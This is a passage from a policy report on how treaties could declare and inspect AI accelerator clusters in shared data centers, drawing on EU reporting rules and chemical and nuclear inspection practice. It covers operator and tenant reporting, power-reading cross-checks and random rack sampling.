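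Line 14 could reveal more across successive registers than it does in any one of them. If the total fell from 24 H100s to 16 after 90 days, a reader would know that a tenant with eight had left or removed its server. A range, such as "fewer than 50 H100s, with no tenant above 16", would hide most such changes and still let inspectors notice a sudden increase in small tenants.

Line 15 is worth including, even though it reveals almost nothing about the bank. It is the state's only claim about half the building, and it means the declaration would be false if Hall 3 contained accelerators.

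States should word all these lines assuming that outsiders may one day read them. The American nuclear declaration carried the IAEA marking "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", and US law exempted it from freedom-of-information requests. But when the President sent the draft to Congress in May 2009, the House ordered it printed, including the site maps, and anyone can now read it.

### Accelerators scattered across a cloud region

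Large cloud providers sell computing by region, which is a group of data centers that customers treat as one location. Suppose a provider has five buildings in a region, each with 2,000 racks. It owns 4,000 H100s in 500 servers. It has put 100 of these servers in each building, each in a different rack with ordinary machines above and below it.

Here every boundary encloses either a single server or the whole region. No wall separates the accelerators from other equipment, and each accelerator shares a circuit with the ordinary machines in its rack. The provider's network connects all 10,000 racks, and no lease divides them because the provider owns the buildings.

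The declared part therefore has to be a list of positions inside a larger site. The state would declare each building as a site, describe its halls in a line or two, and list the 100 racks that contain accelerators. The declaration would also give a single total for the 4,000 H100s, because one company controls them all. Similarly, the standard safeguards agreement lets the IAEA combine measuring points at distinct sites into one balance area if it can still verify the material.

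Each of the five buildings needs its own declared boundary, even though their chips are totaled as one cluster. If a single boundary covered all five, the provider could drive accelerators across town without giving notice, since they would never cross it.

The list of racks reveals little about the provider's customers, because their jobs can run on different machines from one day to the next. But the list covers only 5% of the racks, and the provider could hide an undeclared accelerator in any of the other 9,500. Inspectors watching the doors would have little reason to suspect the server containing it, because servers arrive at the building every day. Inspectors can use serial numbers to check whether a chip is on the list, but only after they have found the chip.

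### One cluster in two halls

Suppose the cloud company in the invented building moves half its servers to Hall 4, where the storage firm has given up some space. The company then has 2,048 H100s at each end of the building, and the cables between them pass above the weather service, the film studio and the bank.

A boundary based on walls gives two separate areas. If a treaty allowed inspections only above 4,000 H100s and counted each area separately, neither could be inspected. But the two areas share a network and one company controls both, so the state should declare them as a single cluster of 4,096. The IAEA's guidelines accept that a site may consist of separate areas, but recommend that the state explain why. They also recommend an explanation when a boundary has an odd shape that seems designed to exclude a building.

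The cable route is harder to handle. If the boundary included everything between the two halls, it would take in the bank, which has nothing to do with the cluster. If it left the route out entirely, someone could connect undeclared accelerators in Hall 3 to the middle of a declared network.

The declaration can instead treat the cables as a crossing with two ends. It would give the number of optical fibers that leave Hall 1, the number that arrive in Hall 4, their total capacity, and a statement that they do not branch on the way. Technicians can test much of this from the declared ends by sending a pulse of light down a fiber and timing the reflections, which show its length and the position of joints or splitters. If 200 fibers leave Hall 1 and only 190 reach Hall 4, the state has to explain where the other ten go.

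## What operators know about their tenants, and who should declare

No single company could fill in the specimen declaration for the invented building. The operator knows which circuits and cooling pipes enter each cage, but the cloud company's 4,096 H100s sit inside closed servers that the operator doesn't own. The cloud company knows its own chips but has to rely on the storage firm's statement that there are no accelerators at the far end of the cable. A treaty therefore has to specify which company must supply each fact and which is responsible if it is false.

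### What a colocation operator can see

Contracts divide responsibility roughly where the operator's knowledge ends. According to *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the landlord is responsible for the physical environment and the tenant for its own servers and the AI models running on them.

On its own side of that line, the operator knows who signed the contract and often something about their finances, because operators commonly run credit checks or ask for financial reports, as Morgan Lewis notes. These checks would complicate a government's attempt to register 512 front companies with eight H100s each. The operator also controls physical access. AI tenants now ask for biometric checks and round-the-clock surveillance, which record who visited which part of the building. Large deliveries come through the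 operator's loading dock, and its technicians usually install the cables that run between cages.

Operators measure electricity better than anything else. Equinix runs more than 280 colocation data centers, and *From the Cluster to the Circuit*, by two of its managers, Frazão and Arnaud, lists what its monitoring software collects: the power each circuit draws, the temperature and humidity in cabinets and cages, and the condition of the mechanical and electrical equipment. Different software schedules the computing jobs and monitors the GPUs, and the people who run the cluster normally don't share its data.

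An operator can still make a good guess about which tenants have accelerators. Frazão and Arnaud write that the newest GPU racks draw up to 200 kilowatts each, compared with the 10 to 20 that traditional data centers were designed for. Racks that draw this much power need liquid cooling, which the operator has to help provide.

The readings don't show how much computing those tenants have, though. If the cloud company replaced its H100s with B200s, which draw about 14 kilowatts per server of eight, the same 5.7 megawatts would run roughly 7,000 H100-equivalents instead of 4,096.

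Some operators know more because they also service their tenants' machines. Equinix, for example, offers to install, monitor and maintain NVIDIA systems that a customer owns, so it has to know which chips those customers have in their racks. Many operators also sell "remote hands", a service in which their technicians work on a tenant's machines at the tenant's request. Equinix has begun connecting its building software to NVIDIA's cluster software so that the staff running the building and the staff running the cluster can see the same information. But these services are optional, and a tenant with something to hide would not choose them.

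Operators know even less about what the machines are doing. The German internet industry association eco says that customers and end users determine the workload, and that operators may have no direct control over how heavily the equipment is used. Eco had an interest in saying this, because it was arguing against rules that would make data centers adjust their electricity use, but the contracts support the claim.

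### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider owns the machines, so it has the purchase records and serial numbers. It also has to know how long each customer uses them, because it charges by the hour or even by the second.

Heim and colleagues argued early on, in 2024, that regulators could use this ordinary business information. They interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. They concluded that, without looking at a customer's code or data, providers could probably work out how much computing a big job used and what type it was, such as training a model or answering users' queries.

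The comparison below combines their findings on cloud providers with what colocation operators normally have.

| Information | Colocation operator | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and payment details | Yes, for its tenants | Yes, though customers can give false ones |
| Power drawn | Yes, by circuit | Yes |
| Model and number of chips | Not normally | Yes |
| Hours each customer used them | No | Yes, from billing |
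| Traffic between servers | No | Yes |
| How busy each chip is | No | Some providers collect it |
| Customer's code and data | No | Not normally |

Billing records are especially useful because customers can hardly alter them. They also give an upper limit on the size of a job. Suppose a customer rents 512 of the cloud company's H100s for 30 days. At the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the most that the customer could have done is:

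512 × 989 trillion × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Real jobs run well below peak performance. At 40% of peak, the total would be about 5 × 10²³, half the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban a new training run. The operator can't tell from the invoice whether the customer trained one model, trained twenty small ones or left the chips idle, but can tell that this customer deserves a closer look, unlike someone who rented eight chips for an afternoon.

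Heim and colleagues recommend recording the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total number of operations. A developer could train a model on 512 chips for a week with one provider, save it, and continue with the next. If the developer used four providers this way, each would see only a quarter of the operations but would still see the customer using 512 chips at once.

Operators are less sure who their customers are, because a determined customer can give a false name or rent through an intermediary. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from the checks that banks make on high-risk clients, such as finding out who ultimately owns the company. They also worry about providers that are AI developers themselves or have close financial ties to one. Such a provider has an unusually strong incentive to help its customer file a false report, since both gain if the model succeeds.

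American policy has only partly followed this idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. The reporting requirement rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked before the department issued a final rule. The November 2026 controls on renting chips to Chinese companies also push providers to identify their customers, because a provider can't otherwise tell whether the controls apply to it.

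### What happened when the EU made operators report

The European Union already requires data center operators to report on their tenants' equipment, as part of an effort to save energy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires annual reports from operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. It explicitly includes colocation, so the operator of the invented building would have to report.

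The operator of a colocation data center could easily fill in most of the EU's reporting form, such as the floor area and the electricity and water consumption. But the form also asks for server computing capacity, disk storage capacity, and incoming and outgoing data traffic. The European Data Centre Association's guide *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024) warned before the first deadline that colocation operators neither own their clients' equipment nor have access to it. The regulation lets operators set up an anonymous system for collecting the figures from tenants, but it doesn't require tenants to provide them.

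Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, found that several of the largest cloud companies had refused to give their data to the EU or to the operators who housed them. Where such a company was the only tenant in a building, it told the operator not to report the building. Tenants also rejected contract clauses that would have required them to help with reporting. A related briefing by Uptime Institute (2025), the industry body where Dietrich works, reports that some tenants said they had no legal duty to share anything, and calls the arrangement "unworkable in practice". Uptime's members include data center operators that would benefit from losing the reporting duty, but the Commission's regulation does leave the gap Uptime describes.

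Even tenants who wanted to cooperate could report the wrong figure. The regulation measures a server's capacity in transactions per second. According to Dietrich, Equinix asked its tenants for transactions per second *per watt*, which measures efficiency. Two identical servers have twice the capacity of one but the same efficiency, so the tenants' answers couldn't be added up to get the building's total capacity. Another operator, exasperated, considered writing to all its tenants in the hope that nobody would reply.

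About 770 data centers reported in the first round, roughly 36% of those that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Colocation can't explain all of the missing reports. In early 2025, 21 countries had still not passed the national laws that the scheme needed, and in three of them operators had no official to report through. Uptime also found incomplete or wrongly completed forms from Microsoft and Google for data centers in the Netherlands that they owned and did not share with tenants.

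Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* describes some submitted figures that were impossible because they showed the computers using more energy than the whole facility containing them. It also reports that colocation mainly affects the data on computing equipment, while electricity and water figures are easier to get.

The European form would be of little use for counting accelerators, even with perfect answers, because it has no entry for them. Its measure of server capacity was designed for ordinary processors. Uptime recommends a separate measure for GPU servers, based on trillions of operations per second, and warns against adding the two together. An operator may also estimate the capacity of new servers from a sample covering 90% of their power. That is sensible for energy statistics, but if all 40 megawatts in the invented building were new servers, the unsampled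 10% could run about 2,850 H100s.

The 500-kilowatt threshold leaves out small buildings, each of which could hold about 350 H100s. The underlying directive also exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. An energy regulator can do its job without reports from these data centers, but an AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out some of the computing that other governments worry about most.

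The EU is building on these reports. On 21 September 2026, the Commission proposed a scheme for rating data centers, and it is also preparing minimum standards, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Both make better data more valuable, and tenants may become more willing to cooperate if a poor rating hurts them. Dietrich and Uptime would prefer that each company send the figures for its own equipment directly to the authorities instead of through the operator.

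### Choosing who declares

A treaty could rely on declarations from the operator, the hardware owner, the cloud provider or a state authority, but each option has drawbacks.

| Candidate | What it knows best | Why it might leave something out | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tenants, power, cooling, visits, cables | Fear of losing a tenant | Host state, often also its home state |
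| Hardware owner | Chip models, quantities, serial numbers | The chips are its own | Host state, less easily if the owner is abroad |
| Cloud provider | Customers and hours of use | Fear of losing customers, or its own AI projects | Host state, often also its home state |
| State authority | What companies, customs and suppliers tell it | The state may be the one cheating | Other parties to the treaty |

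The state makes the formal declaration, but it would depend on companies for the contents, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The practical question is therefore which companies to ask, and the European experience is a strong argument for asking each one only about what it can see for itself.

Whoever controls the machines should therefore report the chips, even if another company owns them. A bank or leasing firm may hold legal title to accelerators that it has never seen. If the cloud company leased its 4,096 H100s, the leasing firm could supply the serial numbers and confirm the total, but it might not know that 16 of the chips were in a storeroom. Control is also the best test for deciding which chips form a cluster.

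The operator should report separately who its tenants are, where they are in the building, how much power they draw and which private cables connect them. A cloud provider would report its own chips because it controls them. If the treaty also covers use, the provider would add a list of customers who rented more than a set amount. In the invented building, the bank would have no reason to tell anyone about its customers, and the operator would have no reason to ask about the cloud company's customers.

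A host state may struggle to compel an owner with no office in the country to declare its hardware. The state could forbid the data center's operator to supply power to a cage until the tenant has registered its accelerators or declared that it has none. The foreign owner would then have a practical reason to comply, even if no local court could enforce an order against it.

The operator's home country may also have power over it. International law lets a state regulate its citizens and companies abroad, and both the United States and China require their companies to hand over certain data wherever it is stored. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to estimate how much of the world's computing such powers could cover. They gathered public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, in 123 countries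 and worth about $360 billion.

| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for 48% of the investment. Much of the investment is in projects with no identified operator, and if American companies ran all of those, their share would be 84%. They account for 75% of the investment whose operator is known.

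The data have other limitations. Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power, but land and construction cost more in some countries than in others. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so two years of rapid building are missing. They also expect their figures for China to be too low, because China publishes little about its projects.

For a declaration, the most important limitation of the 48% figure is its broad use of "operator". Richardson and colleagues applied the word both to companies that run buildings, such as Equinix, and to companies that provide cloud services, such as Amazon Web Services. An American order could produce a list of chips and customers from Amazon, but might produce only tenants' names and power readings from Equinix. The 48% is therefore a rough measure of how much foreign computing Washington could ask about,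 and the answers would vary widely in content.

A government with a legal claim over an operator also may not control the operator's building. The host country, the operator's home country and the customers' countries may all claim authority over one data center, and their demands can conflict. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that US providers store abroad, caused this sort of friction. A host government might reasonably regard an American report on data centers in its territory as spying. If both governments had joined the treaty, the host could declare the site and the operator's home state could file what it knew, giving inspectors two accounts from governments that may not trust each other.

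### Matching the operator's report with the owner's

If the tenant and the operator both report on the same cage, a false declaration is harder to hide because their reports rest on different records. A tenant can leave 300 accelerators off its own list by deleting a line. To make the operator's report agree, the tenant would also have to alter the meter readings, which the operator needs to bill its tenants and pay the electricity company.

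Suppose four tenants of the hypothetical building report their accelerators to the authority, and the operator sends its highest power reading for each tenant. The readings are made up, and the expected power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 1.6 for each of the film studio's four-card machines.

| Tenant | Owner's report | Expected power at full load | Operator's reading | Question it raises |
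|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 4,096 H100s installed | 5,734 kW | 5,500 kW | None |
| Weather service | 512 H100s | 717 kW | 1,060 kW | What uses the other 343 kW? |
| Film studio | 600 graphics cards in 150 machines | 240 kW | 60 kW | Are the cards idle, or gone? |
| Storage firm | No accelerators | About 10 kW per rack | 32 racks at 45 kW | What is in those racks? |

The weather service's extra power could run about 245 more H100s. It may have an innocent explanation, such as a new bank of disks, but the service would have to give one, because an unexplained excess means that something undeclared is drawing power. The film studio's low reading is weaker evidence, since cards use much less power when idle and a studio between films might hardly use them.

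The storage firm shows why readings for individual circuits matter. Its 32 racks could hold 1,000 hidden H100s, with four servers per rack. If the firm had switched off 1.4 megawatts of disks to make room, its total consumption would be the same as before, so a monthly electricity bill would not show the change. The operator could still spot the dense racks in its circuit readings, and would notice any request for extra cooling.

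A firm that cheated carefully could avoid that by putting one server in each of 125 racks and removing enough disks to keep each rack's power steady. Each server would draw about 11 kilowatts, so none of those racks would look unusual. Comparing the operator's report with the owner's would not expose the firm, but shipping records might, because it would need to buy the chips and long cables to connect the servers.

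Matching also reveals who has failed to report. The European scheme does this badly because tenants have no duty to file anything. The operator's list for the invented building has eight tenants. The weather service, the film studio and the cloud company file declarations, the operator's total covers the hospital and the two small firms, and the bank and the storage firm each send a short statement that they have no declarable accelerators. If one tenant is unaccounted for, the authority knows which one to call without having to search the building.

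Matching the operator's report against the owner's assumes that the two are not working together. If one company is both operator and owner, it writes both reports. A government that wants to cheat can also order two separate companies to submit matching reports. The second report then has to come from a source the government doesn't control, such as the chip's foreign manufacturer, the operator's home state or meters that the inspectorate installed itself. Matching is best at catching ordinary mistakes and tenants that deceive their own government.

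### Objections from operators and tenants

Tenants' strongest objection is confidentiality. A rival could use a list of accelerators to work out how fast a company is growing, or how large a model it could train. The Commission's regulation requires governments to keep each data center's figures secret. Only totals are published, and they leave out any category with fewer than three data centers. The Netherlands nevertheless published every form it received in 2024, because Dutch law required it, so tenants who had relied on the regulation's promise of secrecy had good reason to feel misled.

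A treaty would need to require every party to exempt declarations from its publication laws before anyone files one. Uptime suggests that governments that insist on publishing could remove the names and locations. That would help in a city with dozens of similar data centers, but would do little for a 500-megawatt site in a small country, which anyone could identify from its size.

Tenants may also not want their landlord to know what they own, particularly if the landlord sells competing cloud services. Letting tenants report directly to the authority deals with this better than any contract clause. Dietrich would also have companies file under anonymous identifiers, with another identifier for the building. The authority could hold the key that connects the two, which it would need to match reports, and the operator would never see the tenant's figures.

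Operators worry about being punished for a tenant's false statements. Their contracts with tenants usually cap their liability, but those caps don't protect them from government fines. Under the European scheme, operators couldn't check the figures tenants sent them, so EUDCA suggested that governments shield colocation operators from penalties. With separate reports, the operator would be responsible for its tenant list and meter readings, and the tenant for its chips. An operator that knowingly helped a tenant hide accelerators would still be liable, because otherwise the shield would encourage operators to ignore concealment.

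Existing contracts may also forbid an operator to share what it knows. Tenants now negotiate detailed procedures for how a landlord handles requests from law enforcement, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Operators could add a reporting clause when contracts are renewed, but Morgan Lewis notes that some contracts last as long as ten years. A national law would apply to all contracts at once and protect an operator that wants to comply but fears losing a large tenant to a less cooperative competitor.

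Data protection law is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Heim and colleagues point out that European privacy rules protect people and place fewer limits on information about companies, and a report that a company has 4,096 H100s contains no personal data. The operator's visitor logs do contain personal data, but the operator could keep them in the building and show inspectors only the entries relevant to a particular question.

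Smaller firms have a fair complaint about paperwork. Uptime proposes that only companies with at least 200 or 250 kilowatts of equipment in a building should have to report it, measured by the maximum power marked on the machines. That threshold is reasonable for energy statistics, but at 1.4 kilowatts each, 250 kilowatts is enough for about 178 H100s, eleven times the draft agreement's limit of 16. An AI declaration could keep the exemption for ordinary servers, but it would need a separate, much lower threshold for accelerators, counted in chips.

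## Inspecting the declared part without seeing unrelated business

An operator and a tenant can agree on a false figure and file matching reports, so inspectors sometimes have to visit the building. In the hypothetical building, they walk past racks that belong to a bank and a hospital. Chemical inspectors have a similar problem, because a company may make a declared chemical a few meters from a process it wants to keep secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through *managed access*, in which inspectors and their hosts agree on limits that let the inspectors answer their question without learning unrelated secrets.

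### Managed access step by step

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the general rules. Suppose, for example, that inspectors visit the detergents firm described earlier, which makes thiodiglycol in Building 1 and blends its products to a secret recipe in Building 2.

The inspectors arrive with a written mandate from the OPCW's Director-General and may not go beyond it. At a Schedule 2 site like this one, they check the declared quantities, look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and make sure nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol to weapons. The recipe in Building 2 is irrelevant to all three tasks.

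Company staff then use maps to brief the team on the site, its activities and its safety rules, and can explain which areas the firm considers sensitive. The briefing can last up to three hours, though an hour is usually enough, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for British firms.

Next, the team proposes an inspection plan that lists the areas it wants to see, in order. The firm can suggest changes, and government escorts accompany the inspectors along the agreed route. Inspectors may not operate any equipment, so if they want a valve opened or a tank measured, they ask the firm's staff to do it.

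The treaty's section on challenge inspections, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the detailed rules on hiding things. Staff may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. In Building 2, they might cover the labels on the ingredient drums and switch off the screen showing the recipe.

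The host can also limit how many places inspectors see, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. The treaty calls this *random selective access*. If Building 2 has 20 similar storerooms, the firm might agree to open five. The firm can't steer the team away from a particular room because it doesn't know which five the team will pick.

If the firm still refuses full access somewhere, the host state must make every reasonable effort to settle the question another way. Staff could lift part of a cover, or open a locked room so an inspector can see from the doorway that it holds two mixing tanks and no reactor. The inspectors can ask for a photograph of anything that remains unclear, and they include unresolved questions in their report.

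Inspectors may report an "uncertainty" if a site refuses them records or access they need. The UK government describes this as very rare but damaging, because it suggests to other members that the state is breaking the treaty. A British firm that causes an uncertainty can face prosecution.

### Rights inside and outside the declared plant

The notice that a state receives, and the time that inspectors have, depend on the class of plant.

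| Inspection | Minimum notice | Notice runs until the team reaches | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | The country's point of entry | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | The plant site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | The plant site | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production facilities | 120 hours | The plant site | 24 hours |
| Challenge | 12 hours | The country's point of entry | 84 hours |

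All but the challenge inspection are routine, so the OPCW can choose a declared site without suspecting anything. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors focus on the declared plant. The areas they may see include delivery points, pipes, control equipment, waste treatment and the *outside* of the reaction vessels, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. After the first visit, the state and the OPCW usually settle the details in a facility agreement.

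Access to the rest of a Schedule 2 site depends on the facility agreement or, if there is none, on managed access. At Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities, inspectors can ask to see other parts of the site only to clear up an ambiguity, and the state must agree to the extent of that access. Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, the state may even manage access to the declared plants at other chemical production facilities. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for government escorts from India's National Authority, describes inspections at these facilities as usually more like a site tour.

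In a challenge inspection, any member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not, if it explains which treaty obligation it thinks the other state is breaking. Managed access then applies throughout the site. The accused state gets 12 hours' notice, but it may dispute the site's boundaries and has up to 108 hours after the team lands to let the inspectors in. An undeclared site could therefore have five days to prepare, the same as a Schedule 3 plant gets.

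The Convention also limits routine inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other facilities to a combined three a year plus 5% of the state's declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such sites could receive eight inspections a year. If an AI agreement copied this rule, a country with 1,000 declared data centers could receive only 20 a year, so each data center would be inspected once every 50 years on average.

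### The nuclear version

The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol also provides for managed access. A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security requirements, or to avoid spreading information that would help someone build a weapon. The limits on access must not prevent the IAEA from giving credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can say in its declaration where it expects to want such limits, so that the IAEA can know about them before a visit.

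The nuclear rules give inspectors much more freedom within a declared site. They can ask to see any building there without first finding an ambiguity. They normally have to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for a routine inspection. However, the IAEA is not allowed to check every building mechanically.

For a shared data center, the nuclear rule is a better guide to when inspectors may enter undeclared areas, but the chemical rules are more useful for deciding how they do it. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and detect traces of material hidden under a cover. Accelerators leave no such traces, so a data center inspector has to see inside a rack or measure something about it.

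In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI researchers against treating all nuclear verification as one model. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program remains civilian, whereas arms control treaties let states check each other's compliance with agreed limits on weapons. Rules for visiting a commercial data center can borrow from IAEA inspections. But if the data center also houses government or military computing, its owners would fear spying as much as they do at a weapons site. The UK government expects the same difficulty in verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads, where the host would have to manage access to highly sensitive facilities and components.

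### How well the secrets have kept

Governments tested these ideas before they signed the Convention. In 1989 a British minister described a program of trial inspections at military facilities (Hansard, 1989). By November 1990, Britain had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years to find out whether it could demonstrate compliance and still protect its security interests (Hansard, 1990). CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists further British reports from 1991 on civil chemical plants and on two joint trials with Germany. Spain sent the Conference on Disarmament a report on its own trial in 1992.

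No state has ever requested a real challenge inspection, according to the UK government's guide. The hardest tests of the method have therefore all been exercises, where both sides wanted it to work. Routine inspections, of which there were 200 in 2025, provide much better evidence, but mostly about companies that had only trade secrets to hide from the inspectors.

FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that American companies worried about those secrets when the treaty was new. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex forbids inspectors to ask for information they don't need or to record anything unrelated they happen to see. Photographs and plans that the OPCW needs only for inspections of one site can stay locked up at that site. Inspectors must keep confidential information secret even after they leave the organization. But the OPCW accepts no liability if its staff break the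 rules, so a company whose secrets they leak can't recover its losses from the organization.

National governments add their own protections. British law makes unauthorized disclosure a crime. Before the team leaves, British officials check that it has erased its hard drives and is taking only what the site has agreed to. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), American officials aim to notify a company of a routine inspection within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, and they seek a warrant if the owner refuses entry. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. An AI agreement with that exception would be hard to enforce at a data center that hosts both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency.

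The OPCW has a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality, but no one asked it to resolve one between 1997 and May 2016, according to OPCW (2016). This is encouraging but weak evidence that no secrets leaked. A company might never learn that a competitor had its recipe, or might not be able to prove how the competitor got it.

The OPCW has faced leaks and attempted spying in other areas. In 2019, an internal engineering assessment from its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, became public, and an inquiry later found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. In 2018, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers caught beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Neither case involved a factory's trade secrets, but an inspectorate that held floor plans of data centers would face the same kinds of threats.

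### Counting the declared chips

Suppose four inspectors visit the invented building with a mandate to check whether the 5,224 declared accelerators are there and whether Halls 3 and 4 hold an undeclared cluster. The operator briefs them with the floor plan from the declaration. The bank's representative points out racks that hold security equipment and asks to cover the labels.

The inspectors start in the declared cages, where they have the strongest rights. Counting the machines is quick because the declaration lists only 728 in the cages and the storeroom. The inspectors confirm from the door that the cloud company's reserved cage is still empty.

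Inspectors also need to know that each server contains the chips the cloud company declared, because the company could have moved chips to a secret site and left empty cases behind. Its staff can run a command that lists the chips' serial numbers while inspectors watch, but the company could alter the software to cheat. Inspectors should therefore pick some servers at random and have staff open them. If 51 of the company's 512 servers were empty, 408 H100s would be missing, and opening 20 servers would give inspectors an 88% chance of finding at least one empty case.

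Opening servers interrupts the customers who are using them. If each of the 20 servers is out of service for an hour, the company loses 160 chip-hours, or less than 0.2% of its cage's daily capacity. It could move its customers' jobs to other servers first, if the inspectors watch the chosen servers in the meantime.

The inspectors finish this part by following the cloud company's storage cable into Hall 4 and checking that the few racks connected to it contain no accelerators. This takes them into undeclared space, but for a specific reason that the storage firm can understand.

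### Looking for a cluster from the aisle

The claim about Halls 3 and 4 is harder to check, because the inspectors are looking for something that should not be there. They can begin by walking between the closed racks. A full rack of accelerators looks different from a rack of disks, and an inspector can see most of the difference without learning what either one stores.

| Sign | Ordinary storage rack | Rack with four eight-H100 servers | How an owner might disguise it |
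|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 10 kW | About 45 kW | Put one server in each rack |
| Cooling | Normal airflow | Much hotter exhaust air, or pipes for liquid | Switch the servers off |
| Cabling | A few network cables | 32 high-speed ports | Unplug the cables |
| Appearance | Shelves of disks | Four large boxes, each about 36 cm tall | Fit solid doors or false panels |

An owner can disguise each of these signs, but disguising all of them takes work and may create new evidence. Switching servers off for the visit causes a sudden drop in the operator's power readings. The owner would also have to hide or remove any unplugged cables, because 32 loose fibers behind a rack of disks would be hard to explain.

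The inspectors can ask the operator for each circuit's highest reading over the past month and then look closely at any rack above, say, 20 kW. They don't need minute-by-minute readings, which could reveal when the bank processes its payments. This check would catch the storage firm if it packed its hidden H100s into 32 racks, but not if it spread them over 125.

### How many racks to open

To find accelerators scattered one server to a rack, inspectors have to open racks at random. Suppose that *k* of the *N* racks contain hidden accelerators and the inspectors open *n*. The first rack they open is clean with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*. If it is clean, the second is clean with probability (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance of finding nothing, so:

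Chance of finding at least one = 1 − [(*N* − *k*)/*N* × (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *k* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

With 10 racks, two of them hiding accelerators, and three opened, the chance is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), or 53%.

Suppose that Halls 3 and 4 have 3,000 racks between them. The chances are then as follows.

| Racks opened | 4 racks hide 128 H100s | 32 racks hide 1,024 H100s | 125 racks hide 1,000 H100s |
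|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 42% | 88% |
| 100 | 13% | 66% | 99% |
| 200 | 24% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 34% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Spreading the accelerators across more racks makes them harder to notice from the aisle but easier to find by opening racks at random. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to open 267 racks if the chips were in 32 of them, but only 70 if they were in 125. The two methods therefore work best together, because inspectors can find the dense racks from power readings and the scattered ones from a random sample. A firm could try a compromise, such as putting two servers in each of 63 racks, but each of those racks would draw at least 22 kW and stand out in the readings.

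If opening and closing a rack takes five minutes, one pair of inspectors would need a little over eight hours for 100 racks. Two pairs could finish in a little over four, well within the 24 hours that the Convention allows for inspecting the least sensitive plants it covers.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognize an accelerator. Some H100s are cards that fit in ordinary servers, and from the front such a server may look like any other. If inspectors recognized only 80% of the hidden racks they opened, their chance of finding at least one of the 32 racks in a sample of 100 would fall from 66% to about 58%. They could recognize more of them by also looking at the back, or by asking staff to open one server in each rack.

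The figures also hold only if the accelerators are still there when the inspectors arrive. A crew that removed four servers an hour could clear all 125 in about 31 hours, so even the 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant would be too long. Inspectors couldn't tell from an empty rack slot what had been in it. An AI agreement would need notice closer to the IAEA's two hours, or someone watching the exits from the moment the state receives notice.

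The Convention's rules for watching exits would need changes too. In a challenge inspection, the state has 12 hours from the team's arrival in the country to start recording vehicles that leave the site, and inspectors may not search people or personal cars. These rules make sense for tonnes of chemicals, but an employee could drive away with dozens of accelerators in the trunk.

### What the bank and the hospital give away

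A bank has good reason to object when strangers open its racks. They can't read account records from a closed disk, but they can see which server and firewall models the bank uses, how much spare equipment it has, and labels that identify its payment systems, all of which would help someone plan an attack. The hospital has a smaller version of this problem because its server stands in an open rack beside the cloud company's cage, where inspectors can't avoid passing it.

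The chemical rules suggest a way to limit what an inspector sees. A bank employee opens each rack with its labels covered. One inspector looks in, takes no photographs, and records only whether the rack contains accelerators, much as a chemical test can be limited to whether a listed substance is present. For the hospital, the inspector confirms that the server matches the small-tenant total in the operator's report and has no reason to learn what the server does.

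Covers can also hide accelerators, so the bank can't decide alone what to cover. If it wants to keep a whole rack closed, it could show the inspector the cables at the back and the rack's power readings instead. It could also let the inspector look at one shelf at a time, much as shrouds can be partly lifted under the treaty.

The UK government advises chemical firms to use managed access sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion and leads to more questions. But banks that are tenants in a data center would want it at every inspection. An AI agreement should therefore specify standard covers for ordinary tenants in advance, so that inspectors don't treat a covered label as suspicious.

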